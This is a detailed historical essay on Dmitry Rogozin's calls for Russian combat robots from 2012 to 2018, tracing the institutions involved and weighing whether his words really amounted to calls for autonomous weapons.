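# Dmitry Rogozin's public calls for combat robots, 2012–2018

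## Rogozin's office and the institutions built for military robots

Dmitry Rogozin is a Russian nationalist politician who served as deputy prime minister in charge of the defence industry from December 2011 to May 2018. While in office, he repeatedly called for robots to take over dangerous work from soldiers. He promoted unmanned ground vehicles and later a humanoid robot called FEDOR. Western analysts cited his speeches as a sign that Russia planned weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves. How well the speeches support that conclusion depends partly on what Russian officials meant by "robot" and partly on how much of Russian weapons policy Rogozin controlled.

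### The deputy prime minister's powers

Rogozin had just turned 48 when President Dmitry Medvedev appointed him on 23 December 2011. He had co-founded the nationalist party Rodina in 2003 and had been ambassador to NATO since 2008. Konstantin Makiyenko, deputy director of a Moscow defence think tank, wrote in *Rogozin's New Patriotic Post* (2012) that the defence industry saw the appointment as an electoral manoeuvre, since a nationalist in the government might bring patriotic voters to Vladimir Putin in the March 2012 presidential election.

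According to *Russian envoy to NATO appointed as Deputy PM* (2011), Medvedev told Rogozin "to coordinate the development of the defense industry complex" and to oversee the placing and carrying out of defence contracts. Russia had pledged 20 trillion roubles, then about $638 billion, to re-equip its forces over ten years, but the chief military prosecutor estimated that a fifth of the annual defence budget was stolen. Rogozin promised to run the sector with an "iron fist", according to The Moscow Times' *Rogozin Promises 'Iron Fist' To Stop Defense Corruption* (2011).

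In January 2012 a presidential decree made Rogozin chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinates weapons programmes between the ministries, the armed forces and industry. The decree also gave him the right to submit draft presidential decrees on defence-industry matters, TASS reported. Through the commission he could draft plans and mediate disputes. In September 2012 he announced that the commission would begin drawing up the state armament programme for 2016–25, Russia's multi-year plan for developing and buying weapons. He told Interfax (2012) that it was already collecting orders from "our state customers, primarily the Armed Forces".

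The chart of the new government in Winning (2012), in *New Powers That Be*, shows Rogozin supervising the Defence Ministry, with a note that the ministry also reported to Putin. Makiyenko thought this arrangement left Rogozin without real authority. He wrote that ministries controlled their own budgets and that a deputy prime minister had influence only if he belonged to the prime minister's political clan. Defence Minister Anatoly Serdyukov had his own strong ties to Putin, and Makiyenko judged that a fight with him would be "suicidal" for Rogozin.

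The Defence Ministry made the practical decisions about drones. In 2011 the armed forces signed a contract with two firms for Russia's first attack drone, and Nikolai Makarov, the head of the General Staff, said prototype tests would begin in late 2012. In April 2012, four months after Rogozin took office, a first deputy defence minister postponed the tests until 2014, according to The Moscow Times' *Drone Tests Delayed Till 2014* (2012). Rogozin had also said that his commission would act as a "price arbiter" between the ministry and its suppliers, RIA Novosti (2012) reported, but by May 2013 he was telling reporters that the ministry would remain responsible for pricing. Sergei Shoigu, who had by then replaced Serdyukov as minister, had wanted to give up that responsibility, according to The Moscow Times' *Rogozin Says Defense Ministry Won't Be Stripped of Pricing Function* (2013).

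In September 2014 Putin made himself chair of the Military-Industrial Commission and demoted Rogozin to deputy. Bodner (2014), in *Putin Tightens Grip on Russian Defense Industry*, attributed the change to corruption and incompetence in the industry, which had kept the commission from getting weapons delivered on time and on budget. Putin himself said the commission would now deal largely with replacing imports, and so had to coordinate agencies that answered directly to him (quoted in Interfax, *Putin heads military industrial committee, Rogozin becomes deputy*, 2014).

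Observers disagreed about how much Rogozin had lost. In *Putin's Men Tussle for Power as Budgets Shrink*, the Russian journalist Alexander Golts (2014) conceded that Rogozin, as Putin's only first deputy on the commission, could still prepare decisions worth tens of billions of roubles. But a deputy defence minister, Yury Borisov, became the commission's secretary, and Golts concluded that the military would now set the agenda and Shoigu would control the flow of money. Golts and Makiyenko were both writing opinion pieces, and neither had much regard for Rogozin, but their reading fits the organisation chart and the reshuffle.

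### What Russian officials meant by a robot

The word "robot" is used broadly in Russian. Igor Denisov, a deputy head of the state's military research fund, said in 2015 that it covered both remote-controlled platforms and systems that make decisions automatically. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), which surveys Russian military writing for the US Army, quotes him alongside a Russian article that sorts the machines into three generations: controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous.

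A human operator steers a remote-controlled machine and fires its weapons over a communications link. The Platforma-M, a small vehicle armed with a machine gun and four anti-tank grenade launchers, works this way. As of 2019, only a human could decide to open fire, according to the Russian specialists Thomas cites.

In partial autonomy, software does some of the work. Thomas's example is Unikum, a control system that can run ten robots at once. It assigns each robot a role in the group, sends them to favourable positions and searches for targets. An operator remains responsible for attacking whatever the robots find. This arrangement, in which a person must approve each attack, is known as having a human in the loop.

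An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The nearest Russian example is only planned. In CNAS's *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020), Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian unmanned systems, described a test vehicle called Marker, which its developers planned to turn into a fully autonomous weapon. The operator would only designate the target, and Marker would choose its route and weapon. Marker would still not meet the strict definition, because a person would pick the target.

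"Robotization", the official term for bringing unmanned and automated systems into the forces, covers this whole range. Sergei Popov, head of the Defence Ministry's robotics centre, defined it as a set of measures for removing personnel "completely or partially" from dangerous tasks, in an interview that Military Review published as *Artificial intelligence recruits young scientists*. He added that no robot, however clever, could do without human participation. A Russian official who called for combat robots in these years might therefore have meant only a tracked machine gun remotely controlled by a soldier.

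### The drone gap

Russia's interest in military robots grew out of its shortage of drones in the five-day war with Georgia in August 2008. Russia won, but its forces had only one Soviet-era drone system, the Pchela, while Georgia had access to 40 Israeli-made drones, according to Re: Russia's *The Fight Against the Human Factor* (2023), a review of a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Pavel Luzin, a specialist on the Russian military, writes in *Russian Military Drones* (2023) that Russian forces had tried the Pchela in Chechnya and found it almost useless because of technical faults and a short service life. He puts Russia two decades behind the United States and other competitors by the end of the 2000s. The army most urgently needed a way to scout nearby ground and correct artillery fire.

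The ministry first promised drones made in Russia. In April 2009 Vladimir Popovkin, the deputy minister for procurement, said that drones "not inferior to foreign varieties" would appear in a year, as quoted in RIA Novosti's *Russian Armed Forces to acquire new drones in 2010* (2009). A year later he reported that the ministry had spent about 5 billion roubles on unmanned aircraft without result, according to *5 mld rubli zmarnowanych na bsl* (2010) in the Polish aviation magazine Altair. Accounts differ on where the money went and when. Makiyenko (2011), in *Solving the Drone Deficiency*, wrote that one company, Vega, had used up 5 billion roubles, about $158 million, and dated Russia's heavy investment in drones from 2005. Re: Russia says the ministry invested the same sum from 2008. The accounts agree that the spending produced no result.

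So Russia bought drones abroad, an awkward step for the world's second-largest arms exporter. It paid $53 million for 12 Israeli drones, two heavy and ten small, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia buys spy drones from Israel* (2009). The drones, Searcher MkIIs and much smaller Bird Eye 400s, arrived in 2010 for the army to learn on, according to ATO.ru's *Russian army to fly foreign-made drones*. Makiyenko complained that they were two generations older than those the Israeli army flew. Russia also bought licences, and a Russian plant began building the Israeli designs under Russian names in 2012, according to Luzin. The whole fleet was still small, with fewer than 200 drones in 2012 and 2013, according to Bendett.

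On 3 June 2013 Shoigu said that the unmanned aircraft, ground robots and unmanned submersibles Russian firms were developing for his ministry were inferior to foreign ones, according to The Moscow Times' *Domestic Weapons "Inferior"* (2013). The ministry thus shared Rogozin's view that Russia had fallen behind, even if the two might quarrel over prices.

### The Advanced Research Foundation

The institution most closely tied to Rogozin is the Advanced Research Foundation, a state fund for high-risk military research modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Medvedev had raised the idea in 2010, before Rogozin's appointment, observing that Russia had no effective counterpart to DARPA, according to a legal bulletin from JD Supra (2013). In February 2012, less than two months into the job, Rogozin told students at a Moscow technical university that the government had prepared a draft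 law to create the fund, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia May Set Up Defense Research Agency* (2012). Putin sent the bill to parliament that June.

RIA Novosti (2012) reported that Rogozin was due to present it in the State Duma, the lower house, on 4 July. He said the foundation's single purpose was "to close a gap in advanced research with our Western partners" after twenty years of stagnation in Russian military science. He named drones and new materials among the main problem areas. He also wanted work on automated systems, electronics and hypersonic technology because, he argued, other countries could shift the strategic balance if they developed these first. In these remarks, as reported in DefenseMirror's *Russia's New Defense Research Agency To Pursue "High Risk" R&D Projects* (2012), he did not mention ground robots or machines that choose their own targets.

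Putin signed the law on 16 October 2012. The foundation was to sponsor research that might fail but could bring breakthroughs, and the state would keep all intellectual property. It would start with around 100 staff and 150 projects, under a supervisory board and a general director. Both the Defence Ministry and the government would oversee it. These details come from RIA Novosti's *Putin Signs 'DARPA' Future Research Fund Bill* (2012), which translates the foundation's name differently and gives no budget. By comparison, a deputy head of the General Staff said in March 2012 that about 400 defence research projects were already under way, worth an estimated 500 billion roubles ($15.5 billion).

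The foundation grew more slowly than planned. According to the Kremlin transcript *Meeting on the Advanced Research Fund's development* (2016), Putin said in January 2016 that its board had approved "several dozen" projects in three years and that seven were complete. He named combat robots among its priorities.

RIA Novosti called Rogozin "the driver behind creation of the agency", which is fair if it does not credit him with the idea. He was the agency's political sponsor, and it replaced a military-technical commission that he headed. He did not run it from day to day. By 2016 its director was Andrei Grigoriev, who also made striking predictions about robot wars. Grigoriev's words are sometimes hard to tell from Rogozin's in later retellings, and they are not evidence of what Rogozin thought.

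### The laboratory at Kovrov

On 4 June 2013, the day after Shoigu's admission, Rogozin visited Kovrov, a city in central Russia, and announced that a laboratory for military robots would open at the Degtyarev arms factory there. He said members of the Military-Industrial Commission had discussed the decision with the defence and industry ministries. The "battlefield robot" project would be a partnership between the state and private firms, and other factories might join. He conceded that development carried serious risks but said new types of robot for the armed forces would justify them. RIA Novosti's *Russia to Build Military Robots Lab* (2013) ends with a warning from the campaign group Human Rights Watch about "killer robots" that select and engage targets without human intervention. The news agency added this warning; in the remarks it reported, Rogozin did not say how autonomous the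 battlefield robot would be.

Almost a year later, in May 2014, Rogozin's deputy on the commission, Oleg Bochkarev, told a Russian news agency that a military robotics laboratory was "built and already functioning". The Moscow Times' *Laboratory of Killer Robots 'Already Functioning'* (2014) reported this alongside Rogozin's 2013 announcement. Bochkarev gave no location and did not describe the work, so his remark does not establish that the Kovrov laboratory had opened, though he may have meant the same place. The phrase "killer robots" in the headline was the newspaper's.

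Rogozin came closest to starting an institution himself with the laboratory at Kovrov. He chaired the body that took up the plan, and he made the announcement, but he presented it as a joint decision with two ministries, one of which would be the customer for anything the laboratory produced.

### The Defence Ministry's centre and its programme to 2025

The ministry meanwhile set up its own body, the Main Research and Testing Centre for Robotics, following a government order of 15 February 2014. The centre became the ministry's lead research organisation in the field. Popov, its head, said that separate departments had previously dealt with robots without a clear common plan. The centre was to work out which tasks justified using a robot, test prototypes, keep a register of manufacturers and send working groups to factories to select proposals.

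Rogozin was a member of the government that issued the order, and as the deputy prime minister supervising the ministry he may have been involved in it. Popov described the centre's origins and duties at some length but did not mention him. The centre belonged to the ministry, and Rogozin had at most general oversight of it.

Rogozin was even further removed from the last of these institutions. In October 2014 Shoigu approved a programme for creating military robots up to 2025, and according to Popov, Shoigu also led a ministry commission on robotics. The programme document is classified, but Bendett describes it as a plan for unmanned systems in the air, on land, on water and underwater. Writing for the American Foreign Policy Council, he notes that the defence minister has a direct line to the president and that a very small circle often makes the final military decisions.

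Rogozin had stopped chairing the Military-Industrial Commission a month before Shoigu signed the plan setting out which robots the forces should have. He continued to advocate robotization in public for years, but the plan was the work of the Defence Ministry, which he did not run.

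## The calls of 2013 and 2014, and the first Western readings

Rogozin made his early calls for combat robots in 2013 and the first months of 2014, while he still chaired the Military-Industrial Commission. He spoke to reporters at an arms fair, to parliament, on television and in the government's newspaper. He usually presented robots as a way to keep Russian soldiers out of danger. In the March 2014 newspaper interview, he also spoke of machines that would strike "on their own". The phrase reached English-language readers that May, as states met in Geneva for their first talks on autonomous weapons.

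### Rogozin's remarks from May to December 2013

In May 2013 Rogozin said that Russian experts were developing robots to reduce casualties in terrorist attacks and to "neutralize" terrorists. The robots might also carry wounded servicemen and civilians to safety. Other equipment would let the security forces see terrorists through obstacles and hit them from a distance without injuring their hostages. He gave no dates. The RIA Novosti story, which appeared in Defaiya's *Russia Developing Anti-Terror Robots & Systems* (2013), followed his remarks with a long warning from Human Rights Watch about "killer robots". The agency added a similar warning to its June report on the Kovrov laboratory. It was therefore already linking Rogozin's remarks to the debate on autonomous weapons when he was talking about rescue and hostage-taking.

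That September he spoke at an arms fair in Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals. According to The Moscow Times' *Rogozin Outlines Plans for New Weapons at Arms Expo*, the state armament programme for 2016–25 would develop robots for use on the ground, in the air, in space and underwater. It would also revive work on "weapons based on new physical principles", a Soviet term from the 1980s for directed-energy weapons and other exotic devices. Rogozin estimated that such weapons would give Russian soldiers a five-fold advantage over an enemy. As reported, his estimate applied to the exotic weapons at least as much as to the robots.

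Rogozin used the number five again on 7 October, telling the news agency Interfax that the future Russian soldier would "do the job of five" because he would operate a weapon system from beyond the enemy's range. Robots, he said, would keep officers and soldiers away from "the kill zone". He reminded journalists of two remote-controlled machines shown at Nizhny Tagil, one for putting out fires in burning arsenals and one for patrols, and argued that a country able to build a remote-controlled fire engine could build any remote-controlled vehicle. These quotations come from Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Space and Robotic Technology* (2013), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

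Rogozin used almost the same language in Voronezh on 18 October, probably in 2013. He said the new armament programme would favour new weapons over upgrades of old ones. The new weapons would include unmanned systems and robots, which he tied to the need to "remove a human from the lethal area". Interfax's *State's 2025 armament program to prioritize new models* gives the day but not the year. The best evidence for 2013 is that "lethal area" closely resembles the "kill zone" of 7 October 2013, but officials had been drafting the programme since September 2012, so October 2012 is also possible.

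Rogozin added in Voronezh that the main thing was "to create a control system and a system of unkillable communication". That priority makes most sense for remote-controlled robots, which are useless without a link to their operator, while a machine that chose its own targets could keep operating without one.

On 11 December 2013 Rogozin repeated both priorities to the State Duma, saying that the 2016–25 programme should include robotic weapons and automated combat management systems with fast, highly secure communication links. He said robotic technology should have a place in every type of military hardware, on land, in the air and underwater. According to the RIA Novosti report, preserved as Sputnik's *Russia to Focus on Robotic Weaponry in Arms Procurement* (2013), he also said that factories were making small batches of many similar weapons, which was expensive, and called for fewer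 types, built on common modular platforms. His public statement of buying priorities mattered because he chaired the commission drafting the programme. But the programme would not start for another two years, and he did not tell the deputies how independent the robots should be.

### Human-operated avatars

The Advanced Research Foundation was meanwhile planning robots that would copy the movements of a human operator. On 7 August 2013 its trustees approved a three-year programme of eight projects. The most ambitious was the "soldier of the future", to be developed by the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre best known for nuclear physics. The foundation wanted to take the human as far as possible from the line of fire while "giving him control of the robotic devices fighting for him". A representative said the aim was not a "fully equipped cyborg". The foundation did not expect to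 implement the project until after 2020, according to The Moscow Times' *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers*.

On 26 January 2014, Rogozin told the television channel NTV that the government would spend 3 billion roubles ($87 million) that year on robots that worked like those in the film *Avatar*, with the operator controlling the machine's smallest movements. The Moscow Times' *Government Funds Program for Creating Robot Avatars* (2014) quotes him as saying this meant "adapting robotic technologies to the physics of human behavior". He also told NTV that the foundation was working on "robotic underwater cities" for exploring the Arctic shelf.

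Rogozin's figure of 3 billion roubles is hard to reconcile with the foundation's finances. In 2013 the foundation received 2.3 billion roubles for all its projects and set aside about 170 million of that for robot warriors. Either spending on the avatars rose almost eighteenfold in a year, or the 3 billion covered much more than avatars, perhaps the foundation's whole budget. Both Rogozin and the foundation described a machine operated by a person. This work later led to the humanoid robot FEDOR.

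### The March 2014 interview

In March 2014 Rogozin gave an interview to Rossiiskaya Gazeta, the government's daily newspaper. Two English accounts of it appeared in May. *Russia Wants In on a Killer Robot Future* (Eremenko, 2014), in The Moscow Times, reported that Rogozin had described several projects in development, including a remote-controlled android that could drive and shoot. He also mentioned a combat system capable of "delivering strikes on its own", but did not elaborate.

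Mark Gubrud gave a longer version, in rough English, in *Is Russia Leading the World to Autonomous Weapons?* (2014), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns against autonomous weapons. In his version, Rogozin called for robots "fully integrated in the command and control system" that would not only collect intelligence and receive what other parts of the combat system sent them, but "also on their own strike". Eremenko presented the system that could strike on its own as a project already under way, whereas in Gubrud's account Rogozin was stating what he wanted.

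The phrase "on their own" could plausibly mean that the robots choose what to attack, which would make them autonomous weapons. It could also mean that they carry out the attack themselves instead of scouting for artillery or aircraft. Even a remote-controlled gun strikes on its own in this second sense. If the Russian word was *samostoyatelno*, the usual adverb for "independently", the original would also be ambiguous, because the word can mean either without help or without orders.

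The longer version favours the second meaning. Rogozin was contrasting robots that only scout with robots that also strike, and a robot that could strike would have been a step forward for the Russian army whether or not a person picked its targets. He also wanted the robots to be part of the command system and receive something from its other parts, though the English leaves out what. If it was target data, as seems likely, the target would be chosen elsewhere in the network, quite possibly by a person.

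The first meaning is still possible. A robot in a command network can select its own targets, or the network could send it targets that software had picked. But in the same interview Rogozin described the android as remote-controlled. Two months earlier he had been promoting avatars with human operators, and in the Duma he had asked for secure communication links. Given those statements, the sentence most likely describes an armed robot firing as part of a command network. It is the only passage from these months that someone could fairly read as a call for autonomous weapons, and Rogozin did not say enough to rule that reading out.

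### Early readings: ambition and manpower

In October 2013 Eurasia Daily Monitor treated Rogozin's robots as a matter of Russian politics. Like the other first Western commentaries on these speeches, it was not concerned with autonomous weapons. According to the article, Rogozin was more at ease discussing the future than the defence industry's present troubles, and he aimed his rhetoric at the security elite, and at Putin in particular. He promised advanced weapons in the next armament programme but passed over the current one's failure to deliver "weaponry based on new physical principles". The article concluded that he needed some successes soon, before he was blamed for the industry's failures.

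Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russian security at New York University, saw the shortage of soldiers as a practical motive for the Duma speech. The Russian armed forces were at 82 per cent of their intended strength. The number of draft-age men was low, conscripts served only a year, and volunteer recruitment was behind schedule. The ministry wanted 420,000 volunteers by 2017 and had 241,000 in 2013. Galeotti (2014), in *Russia’s shiny new weapons*, described drones and robots as a tempting way to make up for the missing soldiers. He noted that Shoigu seemed to agree with Rogozin, since he had ordered drone research and procurement to go twice as fast.

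Galeotti doubted that it would work. Drones need skilled technicians and operators, and the army already had trouble attracting skilled people. Russia had allotted more than 400 billion roubles to unmanned aircraft up to 2020, which he put at about $1.5 billion a year, against some $4 billion a year in the United States. He also noted that Rogozin himself had questioned whether proposed long-range nuclear drone bombers would survive an enemy's defences.

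This explanation fits Rogozin's words well. "The job of five" is an attractive promise to an army short of men, and it does not depend on the robots choosing their own targets.

### Armed robots for the missile bases

The talk of autonomous weapons began with the Defence Ministry rather than Rogozin. On 12 March 2014 a ministry spokesman, Major Dmitry Andreyev, said that the Strategic Missile Forces had begun testing mobile robots and would deploy them that year at five ballistic missile sites. The robots would patrol, "detect and destroy stationary or moving targets", and give fire support to the human guards, according to Sputnik's *Russian Military to Deploy Security Bots at Missile Bases* (2014). Andreyev did not say who would decide to shoot. Eight days later *Russia Unleashes Armed Robots* (2014), from the American site StrategyPage, noted that Russia had given no details of the vehicles.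 It added only that Russian firms already offered small remote-controlled or robotic machines for bomb disposal and work in radioactive areas.

Most of the trouble came from a report by another state agency, Itar-Tass, that the system could aim, track and hit targets "in automatic and semi-automatic control modes". This could equally mean a gun that finds and shoots people by itself or one that stays pointed at a target after an operator has selected it.

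In April the television programme *Vesti* showed a missile-base robot called Taifun-M, which had a cannon and laser targeting. Sputnik's *Russia Shows Off World-Leading Security Bots for Missile Bases* (2014) reported that guards could operate it over a secure wireless link and that "in the future" it might run on an autonomous artificial intelligence system.

Later reports also point to remote control. In August 2014 Andreyev called the robot a "remote-controlled firing system" and said the forces would start training operators the following year at a military academy in Serpukhov, near Moscow. The machine weighed 900 kilograms, carried a 12.7 mm machine gun, reached 45 kilometres an hour and could fight for ten hours or wait on standby for up to a week. The ministry had promised robots at five sites by the end of 2014 but now expected them by 2020, according to The Moscow Times' *Battle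 Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (2014). In January 2015 Andreyev announced further trials, The Moscow Times (2015) reported. TASS's *Russia’s strategic missile force to test mobile robot at forthcoming exercise* (2016) reported that the ministry was about to begin field-testing a mobile robot in its easternmost missile division in the spring of 2016, two years after the first announcement. A separate, stationary sentry for missile silos passed its military tests at Kozelsk, south of Moscow, that November. It too was "remotely guided", according to Army Recognition's *Russian Strategic Missile Force has tested new armed silo robot* (2016).

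### The claim that Russia led a robotic arms race

In the spring of 2014 the British magazine New Scientist reported that Russia would post fully autonomous armed robots around its missile bases. Its writer, David Hambling, described Russia as "taking the lead in a new robotic arms race".

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who studies campaigns to ban weapons, wrote about the story on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. She wrote that several countries had automated sentries, but that Russia would be the first to announce it was deploying them without a human in the loop. She suggested that the timing might be deliberate, since a state that makes a practice look normal before others can agree to forbid it puts campaigners in a weaker position when negotiations start. She called this tactic norm "anti-preneurship", the reverse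 of activists' work to establish a new norm.

Gubrud objected in the comments under her post. He thought she was relying on four claims, none of them well founded: that Russia was letting robots kill on their own at missile bases, that it led an arms race, that it was defying an international norm against autonomous weapons, and that such a norm was emerging.

On the first claim, Gubrud went back to the material behind New Scientist's story. The magazine described a 900-kilogram robot with a 12.7 mm gun, but the video it linked to showed a much smaller machine. The video's caption listed a 7.62 mm gun, described the system as remote-controlled, and mentioned an "automatic capture function" that kept the gun on target as its mount turned. Gubrud took this to mean that the gun stayed aimed at a target someone had designated, though he allowed that the robot might also pick up targets by their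 movement. He argued that a machine of that size could not be good at telling people apart, and that it would be reckless to let it loose among the staff of a nuclear missile base.

He disputed the idea that Russia was ahead, pointing out that South Korea and Israel already had stationary armed sentries capable of fully autonomous fire. Two American air-defence systems, Aegis on warships and the land-based Patriot, could also fire fully autonomously. People normally stayed in control of all these systems, and he expected them to stay in control of the Russian robot too.

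Carpenter replied that the machine's settings mattered less to her than what a Russian official had said about using it. She then looked for the statement and reported in an update to the post that neither New Scientist nor the sources it linked to quoted any Russian official on the point. She wrote that it was therefore unclear whether a human would control the shooting, and that the episode might "simply be an example of the media misreporting on a political development". She kept her general argument about norms but withdrew Russia as a clear example of it.

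On 6 May, a week before the Geneva talks, Gubrud addressed whether Russia was leading the world to autonomous weapons. He wrote that "the short answer is no" and called the claims "inflated and unwarranted". He quoted both Rogozin's sentence about striking and the agency report on automatic modes, but still reached this conclusion. His scepticism is more persuasive because he campaigned against such weapons and had good reason to raise the alarm about Russia if he thought the evidence was good. The ministry later described the robot as remote-controlled, which also supports his view.

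He thought, however, that all the countries working in this field, Russia included, were moving towards weapons with both a remote-controlled and a fully autonomous mode, and that soldiers would probably switch the autonomous mode on in real combat. Keeping a human in the loop would then be only "a peacetime safety". If he was right, Russia's promises of remote control were weak evidence of how its forces would use the same machines in a war.

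### The first Geneva meeting

Experts from states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch had helped to found the year before, had pressed for the meeting and wanted a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argued that such weapons could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for unlawful killings. Russia took part. According to Gubrud, it had earlier expressed concern at the UN that autonomous weapons threatened human life and international law. It later opposed new rules, as the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) sets out.

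Eremenko wrote up Rogozin's interview during the talks and opened by stating that Russia "does in fact want lethal robots". The Russian experts he approached disagreed about the story. One leading analyst dismissed it as nonsense and refused to have his name connected with it. Alexander Khramchikhin, of the Institute for Political and Military Analysis in Moscow, thought that fully autonomous weapons would probably define future wars. He said Russian prototypes might already be driving around the Advanced Research Foundation's closed testing grounds, but he would not predict when such weapons would be ready. He was speculating and did not claim to know of a particular machine. Rogozin could not be reached. Eremenko also recalled that in 2006 Putin, answering many online questions about giant battle robots, had said their use was "impossible without human agency".

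Within weeks other writers had linked Rogozin's remarks to the ministry's missile-base announcement. On 21 May *War Robot*, a post by stbalbach (2014) on the discussion site MetaFilter, brought together the Geneva talks, the missile-base robots, the plans for a robotics laboratory and a remark by Rogozin that Russia must "conduct battles without any contact so that our boys do not die". One reader quoted a published description of Wolf-2, a Russian armed robot whose operator selected up to ten targets for it to fire at, and objected that it was a drone, no different from other weapons of war. Citing New Scientist, stbalbach replied that the impression was that Russia was trying to build autonomous war robots and might already have one in use. The thread is weak evidence about Russian weapons, but it shows that New Scientist's interpretation was still circulating after Carpenter had corrected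 her post.

At the end of May The Moscow Times began its report on the new robotics laboratory with the words "weeks after expressing an interest in designing lethal robots, the Russian government announced". This almost certainly referred to Rogozin's interview, which the paper had covered two weeks before and now attributed to the government as a whole. On 3 June the state broadcaster, Voice of Russia, published *Combat robots to become Russian army new recruits* (2014), which used the line about "our boys" to present the robots as a way to save soldiers' lives. It added that Shoigu backed the idea and had urged engineers to have robots ready for combat by 2015–17.

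## Intelligent weapons, nuclear launch and the FEDOR robot, 2015–2018

On 28 October 2016 Rogozin told students and young scientists at a university in the Siberian city of Tomsk that the future of weaponry belonged to robots and unmanned aircraft. He also said he was afraid that people might give a machine the right to launch a nuclear strike.

### The two statements at Tomsk

Rogozin began his case for robots with Russia's existing weapons. The armed forces were rearming with Soviet-era designs, and he could "feel it in [his] bones" that these would take the country no further. He drew the same conclusion even from the campaign in Syria, where Russia had been bombing since September 2015. He also said Russia had too few people to defend so large a territory and so had to start using new kinds of weapons. "We are moving towards intelligent weapons because we need them," TASS quoted him as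 saying.

There was little evidence that Russian ground robots had fought in Syria. Russian bomb-disposal units used Uran-6 mine-clearing robots at Palmyra in March 2016, according to *War machine* (2016), an article from the state broadcaster RT. But Russian state media stories that the Syrian army had sent Russian robots into battle had been debunked, according to VICE's *Ivan the Terminator* (apparently also 2016).

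The population argument went further than Rogozin's 2013 remarks, which mostly presented robots as a way to keep soldiers alive. A remote-controlled vehicle protects the person who would otherwise drive it, but it still needs an operator. It does little for a country short of people unless one operator can run several machines or the machines can do more by themselves. The shortage of people is therefore a stronger reason to want autonomy than the danger to soldiers. Rogozin did not draw that conclusion in the Tomsk remarks that TASS reported.

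His nuclear warning appeared in The Moscow Times' *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike*. He said the problem was that "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine", not that Russia would give in to NATO and the Americans. He thought Russia was safe from nuclear attack for now, but expected hypersonic warheads to change that soon. The newspaper did not explain how the two remarks were connected. The link is probably that hypersonic warheads would arrive with less warning, leaving leaders less time to confirm an attack and order a reply. A government that fears replying too late has a reason to automate the order.

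Rogozin feared a machine that would judge that an attack had taken place and retaliate, which is a narrower concern than the headline suggests. He did not say which country might build one, and he did not propose a rule against it.

The two statements are consistent. A robot can replace a soldier under fire while a person still approves each attack, and people can keep the decision to use nuclear weapons however robots are used on the battlefield. Someone could even accept autonomous weapons in conventional war but reject them in nuclear war, where a mistaken response would be far worse, so the warning does not show that Rogozin opposed autonomous weapons in general. However, he gave no principle for where autonomy should stop. He seems to have feared the pressure to react faster in nuclear war, but that pressure exists in conventional war too. Six months later, he praised a robot's training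 in "instant decisions".

### What he meant by "intelligent weapons"

In an interview on *Saturday News*, a show on the state television channel Rossiya 1, Rogozin said that by 2025 Russia would finish creating intelligent weapons and developing new robots and drones. UAWire's *Kremlin*, an English account of the interview, is undated, and its headline attributes the promise to the Kremlin. Rogozin said the plans were part of the state armament programme, but this does not establish the year of the interview, because the programme was first announced for 2016–25 and later changed to 2018–25, and the deadline fits both. The interview most likely dates from 2017 or early 2018, when other officials were describing the new programme in similar terms.

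Rogozin mentioned intelligent weapons alongside "an automated system of communication and reconnaissance", but did not say that the weapons would choose their own targets. He had used a similar phrase with students in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, apparently in 2014. According to DefenceTalk, he told them that the era of high-precision, long-range weapons had arrived, and then said, "The future lies in smart weapons". Smart weapons in this sense include guided missiles whose targets are picked by a person.

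Translation made the phrase sound more definite. In March 2017 an unnamed source on the board of the Military-Industrial Commission, where Rogozin was now Putin's deputy, described the draft programme to TASS. The agency began its report by saying that mass production of weapons "based on artificial intelligence" would be a priority. But the source's quoted words were "intelligence-designed armaments", probably a clumsy rendering of the same Russian expression for intelligent weapons. The source also listed armed robots ("robotized strike complexes") among the priorities under discussion, along with drones, nuclear forces, electronic warfare and transport aircraft.

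Rogozin's role was to review the draft state armament programme. On 1 June 2017 he said the commission had received it two days earlier and had until September to go through "every piece of it" before sending it to Putin, according to Interfax's *State armament program expected to be approved in December* (2017).

A month later he returned to Russia's numerical disadvantage, saying that the country could not match NATO's combined equipment and would not let anyone push it into a "ruinous arms race". He also said that Russia's lag behind the United States and Israel in combat and reconnaissance drones had shrunk quickly and would soon disappear, according to Sputnik's *Russia to Catch Up With US, Israel in Drone Creation Soon* (2017). On Rossiya 1 he echoed the eighteenth-century general Alexander Suvorov, promising to meet aggression with skill and mobility rather than numbers.

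### Ground vehicles, and predictions by other officials

Rogozin said little about particular ground robots in these years, and other people made the bolder claims about them. In the Rossiya 1 interview he said that Russia was finalising new unmanned ground and air vehicles, but he did not name any or say how they would work.

In January 2015 The Moscow Times wrote in *Putin Meets Russia's New Terminator-Style Robot Warrior* that Russia wanted automated tanks and armoured vehicles able to choose and attack targets "without any human assistance". The next paragraph said that human operators would give the final permission to fire, which would keep a human in the loop. The newspaper did not attribute the plan to Rogozin.

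In February 2016, Pavel Popov, a deputy defence minister, went further than Rogozin. He told a Moscow newspaper that the army's robotization programme would bring in combat robots "able to act independently on the battlefield", in units run by a single control system, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016). "Independently" could mean only that the robots would move by themselves, or that they would also decide to shoot.

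The best-known prediction, that robots would replace soldiers, came from Andrei Grigoriev, director of the Advanced Research Foundation, in an interview with RIA Novosti on 6 July 2016. He said that future wars would involve "operators and machines, not soldiers shooting at each other", with powerful robot units fighting on land, at sea, in the air and in space. He expected soldiers to gradually become operators and leave the battlefield, so people would still control the machines. His forecast resembled Rogozin's own remarks about the "kill zone", which may be why later accounts confuse the two men.

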